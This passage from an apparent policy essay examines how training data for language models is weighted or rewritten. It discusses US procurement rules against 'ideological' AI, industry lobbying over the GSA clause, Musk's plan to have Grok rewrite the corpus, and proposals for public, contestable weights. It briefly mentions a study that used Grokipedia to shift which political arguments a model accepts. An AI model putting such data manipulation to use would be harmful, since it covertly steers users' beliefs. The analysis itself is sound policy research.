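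The memo doesn't prescribe a mix of training text. A literal reading of "intentionally" favours leaving the corpus alone, because nobody intends the lean a model picks up from unweighted web pages, whereas a developer that deliberately corrects the lean might be encoding its own judgement. Telling users about the correction could bring it within the exception.

The order is less neutral than the principle. It forbids dogmas "such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). The memo leaves those words out. *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (Axios, 2025) reports that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, had said the order was mainly aimed at DEI. A company that wants government business therefore has more reason to look for a left-wing lean than for a right-wing one.

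Under the memo, agencies must ask vendors for basic documentation. They may also ask for the results of a vendor's own bias tests, and ask whether the vendor changed the model to comply with another government's rules. They can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

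The rules have since changed under pressure from industry. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many agencies, drafted a standard contract clause. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies raised objections, including to the "unbiased AI principles". A trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI asked the agency to require "commercially reasonable efforts" instead of strict compliance.

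The final version requires "reasonable efforts" to make models accurate and objective. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that it mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements. But the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and "other factors determined by the Government", and can suspend their use at any time. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and that a formal rulemaking is due to follow. A day later, the Pentagon issued its own guidance, with template contract language, and told its buyers that following the White House's directives is mandatory.

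The clause also slightly rewards disclosure. If a model's maker publishes the training data, code and parameters, contractors don't have to pass the clause's restrictions on foreign control down to the model's supplier. Publishing only the parameters doesn't qualify a model for this exemption.

These rules are much weaker than China's, because they apply only to what the government buys and a company can decline to sell. They still illustrate capture by companies with a direct stake, which took part in the consultation and got a looser standard, and by the government, which kept the power to test for whatever it chooses.

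### Musk's plan to rewrite the corpus

In June 2025 Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, announced on X that the company would use its Grok model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and then train a new model on the result. He also asked users to send "divisive facts" for training. That October xAI launched Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Elbouanani and colleagues later used to change whose political arguments a model accepted. It is unclear how much of xAI's training text Grok has rewritten.

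There is a reasonable case for rewriting, since the web is full of mistakes that people have copied from one another, and many developers already train on machine-written versions of existing text. But the model that corrects the corpus has learned from uncorrected text, and its owner decides how it should handle disputed claims. Rewriting is also harder to reverse than reweighting, because anyone who has the weights can divide them out to recover the original mix, but nobody can recover an original sentence from its replacement. Musk didn't need to persuade a legislature or a committee, and xAI's users have no formal way to object.

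### When a correction is easiest to defend

A developer should state its baseline before counting anything, because otherwise it could choose whichever baseline produces the result it wants. The baseline can vary with the kind of question. Legal authority suits questions about what the law is, expertise suits questions about measurable facts, and the population is a better guide for broad values.

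The weights should be public, including the zero weights that filters give to excluded sources. Publishing them would help forgers choose whom to imitate, but if they were secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether the reweighting was correcting a skew or imposing a political preference.

The developer should then measure the weights' effects in controlled experiments on small models. The tests should cover factual accuracy and unrelated issues as well as the issue being corrected. Outsiders should write some of the questions, which would partly answer Hickok's objection to self-evaluation.

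People should also be able to contest a weight before the main training run, while it is still easy to change, and someone other than the person who set it should decide the appeal. Washington recommends that developers imitate libraries by building structured, documented collections that serve their users. Librarians choose which books to buy, but readers can browse the catalogue, request missing books and complain about the ones in the collection. To keep the best-funded groups from dominating the appeals, a developer could pay a random sample of the public to review disputed weights.

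Vaccination schedules would be a good place to start reweighting, because each country's health authority publishes recommended ages that researchers can check a model's answers against. If a developer gave more weight to the wrong schedule, a paediatrician could point to the right one. The drinks tax has no baseline that both sides would accept. A developer could still remove duplicates and fake authors from that debate and publish who wrote the rest, but setting each side's share would mean taking a position on whose views should count.
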